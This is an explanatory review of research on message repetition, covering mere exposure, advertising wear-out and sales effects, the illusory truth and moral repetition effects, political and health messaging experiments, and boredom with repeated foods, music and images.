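*What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a teaching summary, describes the second experiment in Cacioppo and Petty's *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (1979). Over headphones, 193 students listened once, three times or five times in succession to a case for increasing their university's funding. Some heard that tuition fees would stay the same, and others that fees would go up by $70 a quarter. They rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, then had three minutes to list the thoughts they'd had while listening.

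Students who heard the message three times agreed with it more than those who heard it once or five times, whether or not what it proposed would cost them money. They had the fewest objections after three hearings and more after five, while their thoughts about other things kept increasing. How many arguments students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed.

Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few hearings give people time to appreciate good arguments. After that, people get bored or feel pushed, and start looking for faults. The students' lists of thoughts fit this account but don't prove it, because students who had already turned against the message might have written down objections to justify the change.

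Repeating a message can make people think about it more carefully or less carefully. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues compared strong and weak arguments in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing* (2004). People who think carefully should find the strong arguments much more persuasive. Repetition increased this difference in persuasiveness when the topic mattered to people personally and reduced it when the topic didn't. Repeating a weak argument may therefore work better for a product people care little about, such as washing-up liquid, than for one that matters to them, such as a mortgage.

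### Banners that readers barely notice

Most ads get much less attention than a speech over headphones. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, studied banner ads that people saw while reading something else. They asked University of Kansas students to read a five-page web article about online education and expect questions on it, while banners at the top of the screen changed every five seconds. One banner advertised a digital camera from Pretec, a brand name they chose because it was unfamiliar and people felt neutral about it. This banner appeared 0, 5 or 20 times, depending on the group.

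Afterwards, half the students rated how positive their reaction to the Pretec banner was, and the other half rated how negative it was. They also tried to identify the brand in an image of the banner that gradually became clearer. In a final test, they said which of two banners had been on the pages. The table covers the 219 students who completed everything, and its last column averages the two halves of each group.

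| Times the banner appeared | Positive reaction (1 to 9) | Negative reaction (1 to 9) | Seconds needed to identify the brand | Picked the right banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.91 | 3.31 | 9.0 | 49% |
| 5 | 4.73 | 3.05 | 8.3 | 54% |
| 20 | 5.11 | 3.39 | 7.9 | 57% |

The gain in positive reactions between 0 and 20 showings was equivalent to a d of about 0.6, slightly above the average in Bornstein's meta-analysis. The difference between 5 and 20 showings was too small to be reliable, but there was no sign that the extra showings made reactions less positive.

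Fang and colleagues conclude that people don't need to recognise an ad to like it more. The banners stayed in plain view, unlike subliminal images, which appear too quickly to see. None of the recognition scores differed reliably from the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but with only about 73 students in each group, the test could have missed a weak memory.

In a second experiment, 304 students read the same article while meditation music played. Those who had seen the banner five times rated it 5.92 out of 9, compared with 4.75 among those who hadn't seen it. A general warning to ignore any influence of the music made little difference. But when the researchers said that the music might make information easier to process, or that it might stir up feelings, students who had seen the banner rated it no higher than those who hadn't. The effect of repetition therefore seems to depend on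 how people interpret the feeling of ease, or fluency, they have when they look at the ad.

The participants rated only the banner ad, not Pretec cameras, and had no chance to buy a camera. People can enjoy an ad without thinking better of the product.

### How many showings are best?

Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled the results of many advertising experiments. On average, attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall increased linearly and had not levelled off by the eighth exposure. An advertiser who wants people to remember a name may therefore have reason to keep repeating an advertisement after attitudes have stopped improving.

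Ten is an average across very different situations. Agreement in Cacioppo and Petty's experiment peaked at three hearings, while liking for the Pretec banner was highest after 20 exposures. Attention may explain much of the difference. Cacioppo and Petty's students had nothing to do but listen, while the people who saw the banner were busy reading a web article. Szpunar's students tired of orchestral music when they listened closely, but not when it played in the background. This fits two-factor theory, in which boredom gradually overtakes the benefit of familiarity.

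Zuidgeest's summary of the meta-analysis, in the marketing article *Want to get your brand ‘on top of mind’?*, also suggests that attention matters. Repetition improves attitudes to a brand more when people don't care much about the purchase (low involvement). A person choosing soap may need to see an ad many times, whereas someone choosing an expensive product soon knows the ad and gets bored with it. Leaving time between showings also strengthens the effect on attitude.

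Repetition improves recall under different conditions, according to Zuidgeest. The gain is larger when the showings come close together and when the ad is embedded in other material. The first finding is surprising, because people usually remember things for longer when they space out their learning. The explanation may be that experimenters often test recall soon after the last showing, when cramming works well. The effects on both recall and attitude fade with time. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) analysed 97 studies of verbal learning and found that the effect of spacing on memory varies with the material and the setting, so no single interval is likely to suit every ad.

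Cox and Cox, in *What Does Familiarity Breed?*, found that people liked complex ads more after seeing them again, but not simple ones. In Madison and Schiölde's music experiment, however, liking rose equally for simple and complex pieces.

Zajonc's logarithmic curve implies that repetition should help unknown brands most. Campbell and Keller (2003), in *Brand Familiarity and Advertising Repetition Effects*, found the opposite in two experiments, one with television ads and one with internet ads. They showed the same advertising under either a familiar or an unfamiliar brand name. Under the unfamiliar name, the advertising became less effective as people saw more of it, and this wear-out came later under the familiar name. Because the advertising was identical, differences in ad quality can't explain the result.

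People may wonder why a company they have never heard of is advertising so much, whereas they expect to see Coca-Cola ads everywhere. Pretec was also unfamiliar, and its banner did not wear out with repetition, but readers who barely notice a banner have little reason to become suspicious of it.

Estimates of the best number of exposures also disagree. WARC, a marketing information service, reports that Jennifer Lee Burton and colleagues estimated that people tolerate more than ten, while earlier research had put the best number between three and ten. Some experiments find no peak. *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024) reports that people became steadily angrier as messages were repeated, but that none of the other reactions measured showed a steady trend or an inverted U.

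### What happens to sales

The largest study of television advertising and sales gives much less encouraging results than the laboratory. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, analysed 288 established American brands of packaged goods from 2010 to 2014, using weekly sales from 12,671 stores. They estimated each brand's advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1 per cent change in advertising. A simplified version of their formula is

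log(sales) = β × log(1 + advertising stock) + other influences,

where β is, to a close approximation, the elasticity. The advertising stock counts this week's ads in full, last week's at 90 per cent, those of the week before at 81 per cent, and so on back through a year. An ad from seven weeks ago counts for slightly less than half. The formula therefore allows for people who see an ad in March and buy the product in April.

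Companies advertise where and when they expect people to buy, which can make ads look more effective than they are. If a soup maker advertises in January, its sales will rise, but they would have risen anyway. Shapiro and colleagues found a median elasticity of 0.030 without correcting for this, and 0.014 after allowing for differences between stores, seasons and months.

The remaining differences in advertising are partly accidental, because companies buy most television slots well in advance and often in bundles, so they can't match every ad to local demand. As a check, the researchers looked only at counties on the borders between television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising. The median was again 0.014.

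The researchers couldn't distinguish the elasticity from zero for two thirds of the brands. It was reliably positive for 26 per cent and reliably negative for 7 per cent. The next table compares the average with earlier estimates, and its last column is calculated from the elasticities.

| Evidence | Average elasticity | Extra sales from doubling the advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews of published estimates | Above 0.15 | More than 11% |
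| Experiments on 141 brands in the 1980s | 0.05 for established products | 3.5% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, 288 brands | 0.023 | 1.6% |

For a brand with the median advertising elasticity, doubling advertising would raise sales by only 1 per cent. A 1 per cent price cut raised the median brand's sales by about 1.6 per cent.

Assuming a manufacturer's profit margin of 30 per cent of the retail price, a typical week's television advertising returned about 12 cents per dollar spent, and only 12 per cent of brands made money on it. About a third of brands did better with their year-round schedule than they would have with no television advertising.

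The experiments from the 1980s are valuable because Leonard Lodish and colleagues randomly varied which ads households saw over cable. Each test had at most about 3,000 households, so results for single brands were probably imprecise. Shapiro and colleagues think television advertising may have become less effective since then, though different methods could also explain some of the drop from 0.05 to 0.023.

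Advertising in other media may work better. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) pooled studies of several media and reported that advertising was less effective overall than earlier reviews had found. Internet advertising had the highest elasticity. But online ads often go to people who are already looking for a product, so studies that don't assign ads at random may overestimate the ads' effect by including purchases those people would have made anyway.

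### Why the effect shrinks in shops

The laboratory d of 0.6 and the sales elasticity of 0.014 aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Fang's experiment compared 20 showings with none, while an elasticity describes how much sales change when a brand that already advertises does slightly more. With the median elasticity and the median amount of advertising, the sales formula implies that a brand sells about 9 per cent more than it would with no ads. This calculation assumes that the formula still holds when advertising stops completely, but it suggests that the laboratory effect looks larger partly because it was measured against no ads at all.

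Familiarity probably explains another part. Households saw the median brand's ads roughly 18 times a year on average, and most shoppers had also seen the product on shelves for years. If liking follows Zajonc's curve, one more viewing can add very little. Shapiro and colleagues therefore warn that their results may not apply to new products.

Experimenters also create unusually good conditions for repetition to have an effect. They make sure the ad is on the screen, show few rival brands and ask for a rating within minutes. A viewer at home may leave the room during the break, see three competing ads and not go shopping until Saturday. Price, habit and what the rest of the family will eat also affect what the viewer buys, whereas a student rating a Pretec banner has almost nothing but the banner to judge by.

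Selective publication makes the gap look wider. The reviews that found average elasticities above 0.15 relied on published estimates, whereas Shapiro and colleagues included every brand that met their criteria, whatever the result.

### Liking, information and memory

Even when advertising does increase sales, repetition by itself may not be the cause. The advertising stock counts the twentieth showing of an old ad the same as the first showing of a new one, and sales figures don't separate the different ways an ad can work. An ad may tell people about a new flavour, or its claim may seem truer when they hear it again. Other ads may work through evaluative conditioning, by pairing the brand with something people already like, such as a beach or a popular actor.

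Advertising can also increase sales without changing what anybody likes. Someone who runs into a shop for painkillers may look only for the brand that comes to mind first. Baker, Hutchinson and colleagues note in *Brand Familiarity and Advertising* that brand awareness is closely linked to choice, though this is partly because people keep seeing the brands they buy. An experimenter could separate memory from liking by showing some shoppers every available brand and asking others to name one from memory. If the advertised brand did better only in the second group, its advantage would come from memory.

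In the online experiment with invented food brands, people saw no arguments or attractive pictures, and repetition had a tiny effect. Repetition had a much larger effect with Fang's banners, which also lacked arguments but included photographs of cameras. The studies also differed in that Fang's students rated an ad, while the online volunteers rated brands.

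## Does repeating an idea make it seem truer or more acceptable?

People judge a claim slightly truer when they have seen or heard it before, and they condemn a misdeed slightly less after reading about it several times. A series of one-sided messages can change opinions of products and politicians much more, but such messages usually also tell people something new.

Believing a claim, liking a position and condemning an act are different, and repetition could change one without changing the others. Someone who keeps reading that the council will close the swimming pool may become more certain that the plan is real but still hate it. They may also grow less angry about it without coming to like it.

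### The truth effect

In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements over several sessions, repeating some statements and showing others only once. The repeated statements got higher ratings whether or not they were true, according to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026). Psychologists call this the truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

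Treating a repeated claim as true is often sensible, because people generally hear a fact more often than any one of its many false versions. The rule fails when somebody repeats a falsehood on purpose. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about misleading advertisements.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies that found no effect and probably went unpublished, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time. The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because readers are warier of them.

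Ye and colleagues left out experiments in which people saw or heard a statement more than once before judging it, so these figures measure the effect of a single earlier exposure. The effect may also depend on the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar statements. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites research in which it appeared reliably only when people judged both kinds together.

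### Warnings and prior knowledge

What people do when they first meet a statement makes a large difference.

| At the first encounter, people | Average truth effect |
|---|---|
| Just read or listened | 0.47 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was | 0.42 |
| Got a general warning that some statements might be false | 0.34 |
| Judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
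| Got a sign that this particular statement was false | −0.18 |

The minus sign means that people judged the repeated statements less true than new ones. These averages come from different sets of studies, which also varied in other ways. After Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences, general warnings made no reliable difference, but judging whether statements were true at the start still did. The protection seems to wear off after about two days.

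Signs that a statement was false also varied in their effect. Labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect, while telling people at the end of the first phase which statements were false had a very large one. Each finding is based on seven or fewer results.

Knowing the facts only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. In some experiments, repetition made people more inclined to believe statements that contradicted what they knew, though it did not reliably do so for wildly implausible statements. Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed 32 studies, converting all the ratings to a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). The truth effect, meaning how much repetition raises belief, had a standard deviation between people of about 0.32 for trivia that almost nobody knew, but only 0.02 for trivia that most people knew. Studies with little variation also tended to have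 a small average effect, so repetition probably does little to change beliefs about facts people are sure of.

### Are some people more susceptible?

Studies disagree about whether personality or thinking style affects how strongly people respond to repetition. Large studies by De Keersmaecker and colleagues found no link with cognitive ability or a preference for careful thought. Stump and colleagues did find a link with a preference for careful thought, but that link was weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

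Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that many experiments measure individuals too imprecisely to settle the matter. Reliability here means how closely people's scores would match if they took the same test again, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). It follows the formula

reliability = γ² ÷ (γ² + 2/L),

where L is the number of old statements each person rates, along with the same number of new ones. The ratio γ compares real differences between people with the random variation in one person's ratings. Its median across the studies was 0.41. With 20 old and 20 new statements, that gives a reliability of about 0.63. Reaching 0.9 would take about 107 of each, which is more than any of the 32 studies used. An experiment with 20 of each could easily miss a real link with personality.

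The reanalysis shows that people differ, at least when they judge unfamiliar trivia soon after seeing it. Earlier work suggests that some people show a truth effect, others show none, and nobody consistently shows the reverse. Professional fact-checkers are susceptible too.

### Wrongdoing that seems truer and less wrong

Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, reported seven experiments in which 3,301 participants judged a misdeed less severely after repeatedly seeing the same description of it. The repetitions were minutes apart, and Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect also occurs in daily life.

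Researchers texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing for 15 days. Some of the stories were false, including one about headphones that exploded in a man's ear. Participants replied to each text with a rating of how interesting the headline was. On the sixteenth day, they rated eight false headlines they had already received and eight new ones on scales from 0 to 100. They had seen each old headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting this showing. The researchers rotated the headlines between people, as Zajonc had done with his nonsense words.

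Headlines that people had already seen seemed truer than new ones, and the acts they described seemed less unethical. The first few showings affected both ratings the most, according to Vanderbilt University (2023), where two of the researchers worked.

It is surprising that repetition makes people more lenient about misconduct, since we might expect them to condemn an act more when it seems more likely to have happened. Pillai and colleagues think the leniency comes mainly from fading anger. People partly judge how wrong something is by how upset they feel, and a story becomes less upsetting with repetition. The researchers also considered whether repetition makes misconduct seem more common and therefore more normal, but earlier support for that idea was inconsistent.

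Repetition changes moral judgement only slightly. *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes an experiment in which 1,003 British participants read about the same misdeeds in headlines from different news outlets. They rated familiar misdeeds 68.7 out of 100 for wrongness and new ones 70.5. In a second experiment, different social media users appeared to share the same headline, and the ratings were 72.6 for familiar misdeeds and 75.7 for new ones. Participants still thought the acts seriously wrong, and the results don't suggest that they had come to like them.

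Seeing an idea just once before can make it seem slightly truer and more acceptable. Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, showed Americans flattering stereotypes, such as "Italians are family-oriented", for two seconds each. One group of 90 then rated the stereotypes they had seen as slightly truer than those they had not (65.6 against 63.2 out of 100). A second group of 90, who first read about the harm in judging people by stereotypes, rated it slightly less wrong to apply the ones they had seen (42.1 against 44.2). Most of the stereotypes must already have been familiar, which may have limited the effect.

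### Two weeks of articles about dietary supplements

Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, studied attitudes to dietary supplements. They randomly assigned Romanian volunteers, mostly students, to four groups. Each volunteer read one article of about 500 words a day on 12 days over two weeks. One group read only articles in favour of supplements, another read only articles against them, and a third alternated between the two. A control group read about space exploration.

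The 228 people who finished rated how effective and how harmful supplements were and whether they would recommend them to a loved one. The scores below combine the three answers on a scale from 0 to 300, where higher means more favourable.

| Articles | Before | After two weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 190 | 206 | +16 |
| Against | 202 | 148 | −54 |
| Alternating | 200 | 176 | −24 |
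| Space exploration | 204 | 188 | −16 |

Secară and Opre conclude that negative articles had the strongest influence, partly because the favourable group's final score was not reliably higher than the control group's. But the favourable group had started lowest, and the control group's score fell. Relative to the change in the control group, the favourable articles raised attitudes by 32 points and the hostile ones lowered them by 38, so the two effects were much closer in size than this conclusion suggests. About a third of the volunteers dropped out, which could have affected either figure.

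The alternating group's decline is hard to interpret because a software error put a negative article just before every test. A reaction-time test of automatic associations with supplements showed no reliable change in any group.

Secară and Opre attribute the changes largely to repetition. They argue that better arguments can't explain them, because the groups trusted their articles equally. But equal trust doesn't rule out persuasion, because a reader who trusts an article about harmful interactions with medicines has good reason to think worse of supplements. Both one-sided groups also repeatedly read words such as "vitamins" and "minerals", and mere exposure to those words should have made them like supplements more. Their attitudes moved in opposite directions, so the articles' content must have mattered.

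### Repeated political messages

Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reported much larger shifts in three experiments with 1,488 American voters. Participants read short biographies of two candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used an imitation of Google, Twitter or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that favoured one candidate, and answered the same questions again. Most did this three times in a row.

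In the 2016 Google experiment, pages favouring either Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton appeared at the top of the search results. The other two experiments used Australian candidates whom the participants barely knew. On the imitation Twitter, two of the 14 posts in each round were alerts with bad news about one candidate. With the imitation Alexa, people chose two questions per round and heard slanted answers.

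The main measure was the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 people prefer a candidate at the start, a 22.6 per cent increase brings the number to about 61, and a 98.6 per cent increase brings it to about 99. The last two columns of the table below show the change in liking after three rounds, on a ten-point scale.

| Imitation service | Vote increase, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Liking for favoured candidate | Liking for opponent |
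|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% | +0.11 | −0.83 |
| Twitter | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% | +0.05 | −3.67 |
| Alexa | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% | +1.14 | −2.55 |

Epstein and colleagues call this growth over successive rounds the multiple exposure effect. They say its only major difference from other effects of repeated exposure is that it concerns biased content on the internet. A more important difference here is that the experiments mostly used new material. Every Twitter alert was new, and people chose from fresh questions for Alexa in each round. Only the Google experiment reused material, and there a third of the results in the second set and two thirds of those in the third came from earlier rounds. Participants were therefore mostly collecting more reasons to prefer one candidate.

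The liking scores support this reading. The Twitter alerts repeatedly showed people one politician's name, and they liked him much less because the news about him was bad. Mere exposure should have made them like him slightly more.

These conditions also made votes unusually easy to change. Participants had few other facts about the Australian candidates, heard no reply from the other side and answered within minutes. In real elections, people know more and hear competing messages. The researchers did not register their methods in advance and don't know how long the shifts last. Secară and Opre cite recent research in which political echo chambers did little to polarise most users.

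### How much is due to repetition alone?

Experiments on the truth effect and on moral judgment give the best estimates, because people saw the same statement or story again without any new argument. Seeing a claim once before raises belief in it by about 0.41 standard deviations for trivia and other plain statements, and by 0.17 for headlines. When people see repeated reports of the same wrongdoing, they condemn it less, by roughly two or three points out of 100.

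Nobody yet knows how much of the change in people's attitudes to products and politicians is due to repetition. In Epstein's experiments, the first round alone produced 63 to 73 per cent of the final shift in votes. Repetition across rounds could explain at most the rest, and new information could explain all of that instead.

Cacioppo and Petty's experiment on university funding comes closer to testing whether repetition makes an idea more acceptable, because students heard identical arguments each time. They agreed most after three hearings. Repetition can therefore win some support, though part of the gain may come from understanding the arguments better.

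An experimenter could separate the effect of repetition from that of new material by giving one group a single article, another the same article every day, and a third a different article on the same side every day. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of repetition, and comparing the last two would show what new material adds. Without such a comparison, a large change of opinion after weeks of one-sided reading is better evidence of persuasion than of mere exposure.

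## When does repetition lead to boredom or dislike?

People are most likely to tire of something when they encounter it many times in a short period, have to pay attention each time and see or do little else in between. Their liking then usually rises, levels off and sometimes falls. Gaps and variety delay the fall, so there is no fixed number of repetitions at which it begins. People often continue to dislike things they disliked from the start, and repetition sometimes makes the dislike worse.

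### A curve that rises and falls

Zajonc's logarithmic curve flattens out but never turns down. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) estimated 268 curves from 81 articles, covering recognition and familiarity as well as liking. For the mere exposure effect, it found a positive slope and a negative quadratic term, which together make an inverted U. The slope adds the same amount of liking with every exposure. The quadratic term subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the number of exposures, so it has little effect at first but eventually outweighs the slope, and liking falls.

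An invented formula shows how this works:

liking = a + 0.10n − 0.002n²,

where a is liking at the start and n is the number of exposures. The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Exposures | Slope adds | Quadratic term subtracts | Change in liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 3.20 | +0.80 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 60 | 6.00 | 7.20 | −1.20 |

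Liking peaks at 25 exposures and returns to its original level by 50, so an experimenter who stopped at ten would conclude that repetition increases liking, while one who compared 50 exposures with none would conclude that it has no effect.

A negative quadratic term is not enough to show that liking fell, because a curve that only flattens can produce one too. The logarithmic curve for Zajonc's nonsense words gives ratings of 2.56 with no showings, 3.33 after ten and 3.61 after 25. A quadratic curve through those three points peaks between 21 and 22 showings and then falls, although the ratings never fell. Only experiments that continue past the peak can show a real decline, as Szpunar's did with orchestral music.

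Liking can also level off after very few exposures. In the online experiment with invented food brands, Van Dessel and colleagues compared brands that people had seen 0, 2 and 12 times. Among people who correctly remembered which brand had appeared more often, two showings raised liking by 0.19 points on the nine-point scale, and 12 showings by 0.15.

Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U with every kind of visual stimulus but not with sounds. It appeared when people gave their ratings after all the exposures were over, and whether experimenters showed one item repeatedly or mixed it with others. Exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute produced it, but those in between did not. Boredom alone can't easily explain that gap. Musical excerpts often last between ten seconds and a minute, so the gap may partly reflect experimenters' use of music at those lengths. Montoya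 and colleagues concluded that no existing model accounts for all of their findings.

### Why songs wear out when laboratory sounds don't

The result for sounds seems to conflict with the ordinary experience of tiring of hit songs, and with the Deezer data, where interest in new songs peaked at about the twelfth encounter. But an average over many experiments can hide a decline in liking that occurs in only some of them. Szpunar's students, for instance, tired of orchestral music only when they listened closely. Pooling their ratings with those of the background listeners would produce a much flatter curve.

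Streaming data and liking ratings also measure different things. Someone may skip a song on Deezer because they want a change that evening, but still rate it highly. The streaming data are therefore better evidence that people want a break from a song than that they have stopped liking it.

### Boredom depends on what else people see

In 1990 Robert Bornstein, Amy Kale and Karen Cornell tested whether boredom limits the mere exposure effect. They compared simple line drawings with more interesting optical illusions and found that repetition increased liking more for the illusions. In a second experiment, people who are easily bored showed a weaker effect than people who aren't. Both results fit the two-factor account of familiarity and boredom.

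According to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, the psychologist David Stang argued that people enjoy learning about something new and finish learning about simple things faster. Simple drawings might therefore become boring sooner than complex ones, but Madison and Schiölde found no such difference for music.

The length of the list also affects boredom. In three experiments, 186 people pronounced each Turkish word on a list 3, 9 or 27 times. When the list was short, boredom increased with repetition. When the researchers added more words, which made the repetition less obvious, the boredom disappeared even though each word was repeated just as often. A longer list also puts more time and variety between repetitions, so it is hard to say which of these helped.

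Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that people like frequent items partly because these stand out from the rest. They compared older experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. People rated these characters 0.77 on a scale from −3 to 3 when others in the series appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Sessions with 243 showings are also longer and duller, which could have lowered every rating. Mrkva and Van Boven therefore ran an experiment that varied the relative and absolute number of showings separately. People gave higher ratings to items shown nine times when the other items appeared fewer than nine times, and the absolute number of showings made no significant difference.

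People can also see a name many times without tiring of it if they are busy with something else. In *Headlines win elections* (2023), Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues had people follow share prices through 40 pages of an invented newspaper. They chose 40 because earlier work suggested that the effect can reverse at 30 or more showings. Every page had a different headline, and in the first three experiments 95 per cent of the headlines named the same politician. When the news was neutral or mildly positive, people tended to vote for that politician over the rarely mentioned rival. In the first experiment about 80 per cent did so (calculated from the published effect size). But people also judged the frequently named politician more active and assertive, so they may have inferred something from the coverage instead of just liking the name.

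### Leaving time to recover

Boredom seems to fade faster than familiarity. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found stronger exposure effects when experimenters left a delay before asking for ratings. Stang noted that most experiments with paintings had left no delay between the first and second viewing, and suggested this as one reason the exposure effect looked weak in them. If so, some of the decline in liking seen in laboratory experiments is temporary, and a person who is sick of a picture at the end of a session may enjoy seeing it again a week later.

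Spacing the exposures themselves gives people the same chance to recover. This may be partly why Madison and Schiölde's daily listeners did not tire of the music, while Szpunar's close listeners did. The infants in Maier's study had a day's break between servings of the disliked purée. They might have responded less well to eight servings in two days, but the study did not test this.

### Tiring of a food

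People tire of foods on two timescales, the shorter of which is a single meal. As someone eats a food, it becomes less pleasant, while other foods keep most of their appeal. The nutrition researcher Barbara Rolls and her colleagues called this sensory-specific satiety in 1981. It explains why a person who doesn't want another potato can still want ice cream. Fullness can't be the whole reason, because it should make the ice cream less appealing too.

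Variety restores enjoyment within the meal, and people eat more as a result. Rolls and colleagues found that people ate a third more when they got sandwiches with four different fillings than when they got one filling. People also ate about a fifth more when they got three yoghurts that differed in flavour, colour and texture than when they got a single yoghurt, even if it was their favourite. Three fruit yoghurts that differed only in flavour did not raise intake, so the differences apparently have to be large enough to notice.

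Over weeks or months, people can get bored with a food even if they start each meal hungry. In 1985 Rolls and a colleague reported on refugees from Ethiopia who had eaten the same three foods for about six months. The refugees found those foods less pleasant than three new ones. People who had arrived two days earlier did not clearly prefer the new foods. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a 2011 experiment with random assignment produced a similar result. Leonard Epstein and his colleagues served 32 women macaroni and cheese five times, either daily for a week or weekly for five weeks. The women who ate it daily tired of it faster and ate less.

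Noticing the differences between foods can also slow boredom. In 2008 the marketing researcher Joseph Redden had two groups eat the same jelly beans, one after another. People who saw the flavour of each one, such as cherry or orange, got bored more slowly than those who saw only that it was another jelly bean.

Repetition can also reduce liking for music. *Changing the Tune* describes an experiment in which listeners heard up to eight presentations of music expressing one emotion. Their liking for that kind of music fell with repetition, while their liking for music expressing a contrasting emotion did not. After eight presentations, they liked the contrasting music significantly more.

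### Rating every time or only at the end

Ratings tend to fall in studies of aesthetic fatigue, where people judge pictures at every exposure, and to rise in studies of mere exposure, where people judge them only after the exposures are over. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, think the timing of the ratings may explain the difference. Kail and Freeman described an early example in 1973. Daniel Berlyne had collected ratings during the exposures and found the opposite of Harrison and Crandall, who had collected them afterwards.

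Rating a picture after every exposure could lower liking because judging it takes more attention than glancing at it, and close attention tends to bring boredom sooner. These ratings also reflect any boredom people feel at that moment, which might be gone by the next day. People who remember their last answer may repeat it, which would hide any rise or fall in liking.

Liu and colleagues had 40 people look at 40 photographs of buildings for five seconds each and judge whether each was beautiful. After a two-minute break, the participants judged all the photographs again. Half the photographs were ordinary, and the other half combined nine overlapping exposures, which made the buildings hard to make out. People called 59 per cent of the ordinary photographs beautiful the first time and 57 per cent the second. For the overlapping ones, the figures were 30 and 31 per cent. Neither change was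 statistically reliable.

In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, a response that researchers link to sustained attention was weaker at the second viewing of the ordinary photographs, but not reliably weaker for the overlapping ones. Interest may therefore start to fade before people change their ratings. Tiredness could also have weakened the response, since the second viewing always came later, although tiredness should have affected both kinds of photograph. Everybody gave a judgement at both viewings, so the experiment can't show what difference judging made.

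Liking can rise even when people rate the same things repeatedly. It rose in Moreland and Zajonc's experiment with photographs and in Madison and Schiölde's with music, though days passed between ratings in both. Carbon, Gerger and Leder's *Contributions of boredom to liking judgments over time* describes research in which people found highly innovative designs unattractive at first but appreciated them more after evaluating them repeatedly. Liking can also fail to rise when people look without judging. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 Vienna students who only looked at portraits, for half a second at a time, did not come to like them more. A direct test of the effect of rating would show everyone the same pictures equally often and randomly assign people to rate them each time or only at the end.

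### Things people dislike from the start

Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had 40 people smell the same seven pens in six sessions at least a day apart. By the last session, people rated lilac and shampoo as more pleasant than at the start. Their ratings of cheese and faeces did not improve, although these smells had become more familiar. Ratings of strawberry, the most pleasant smell, did not improve either, even though the researchers argue they still had room to rise.

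The largest gain, 111 points on a 600-point scale, was for a pen with no smell in it. People also came to rate this pen as smelling stronger, so part of the gain may reflect how they used the scales. A general drift towards more favourable ratings can't explain all the results, because it should have raised the ratings for cheese and faeces too.

Repetition sometimes makes dislike worse. The conference poster *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli* (Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, 2019) reported this for unpleasant images, and other researchers have found it with bad paintings. One possible reason is that repetition makes things stand out, and people form stronger opinions of things that stand out. Mrkva and Van Boven expect repetition to make people both like a thing more and judge it more extremely. These two effects add up for a pleasant thing but oppose each other for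 an unpleasant one, so liking for the unpleasant thing may barely change.

Early reports of growing dislike were less convincing. In one experiment reviewed by Zajonc and colleagues, people came to like abstract paintings they had disliked at first even less, but the fall was only marginally significant. In another, which used photographs of men in unfavourable settings, the fall was not significant. Those photographs also showed the same man dressed as a priest or as a prisoner. Each showing paired the man with a prisoner's clothes, much as Zajonc's own experiment paired people with a named crime, so any fall in liking could come from evaluative conditioning. The negative headlines used by Pfister and colleagues raise the same problem. When the news about the politician named more often was decidedly bad, voters no longer clearly preferred either name.

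Some dislikes do weaken with exposure. Delplanque and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less negative about harmless caged snakes and angry faces, and most of the infants in Maier's study came to accept a purée they had refused. The participants may have learned that what they disliked was harmless. Learning this helps less with the smell of faeces, which is just as unpleasant to people who know it is harmless.

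## Can liking grow without awareness?

People can come to like something without remembering their earlier exposures to it or knowing that anyone planned them. It is much less certain that they can come to like something they never consciously saw.

Suppose a commuter walks past the same soft-drink poster every morning and gradually comes to like the logo. The commuter might be unaware of any of four things.

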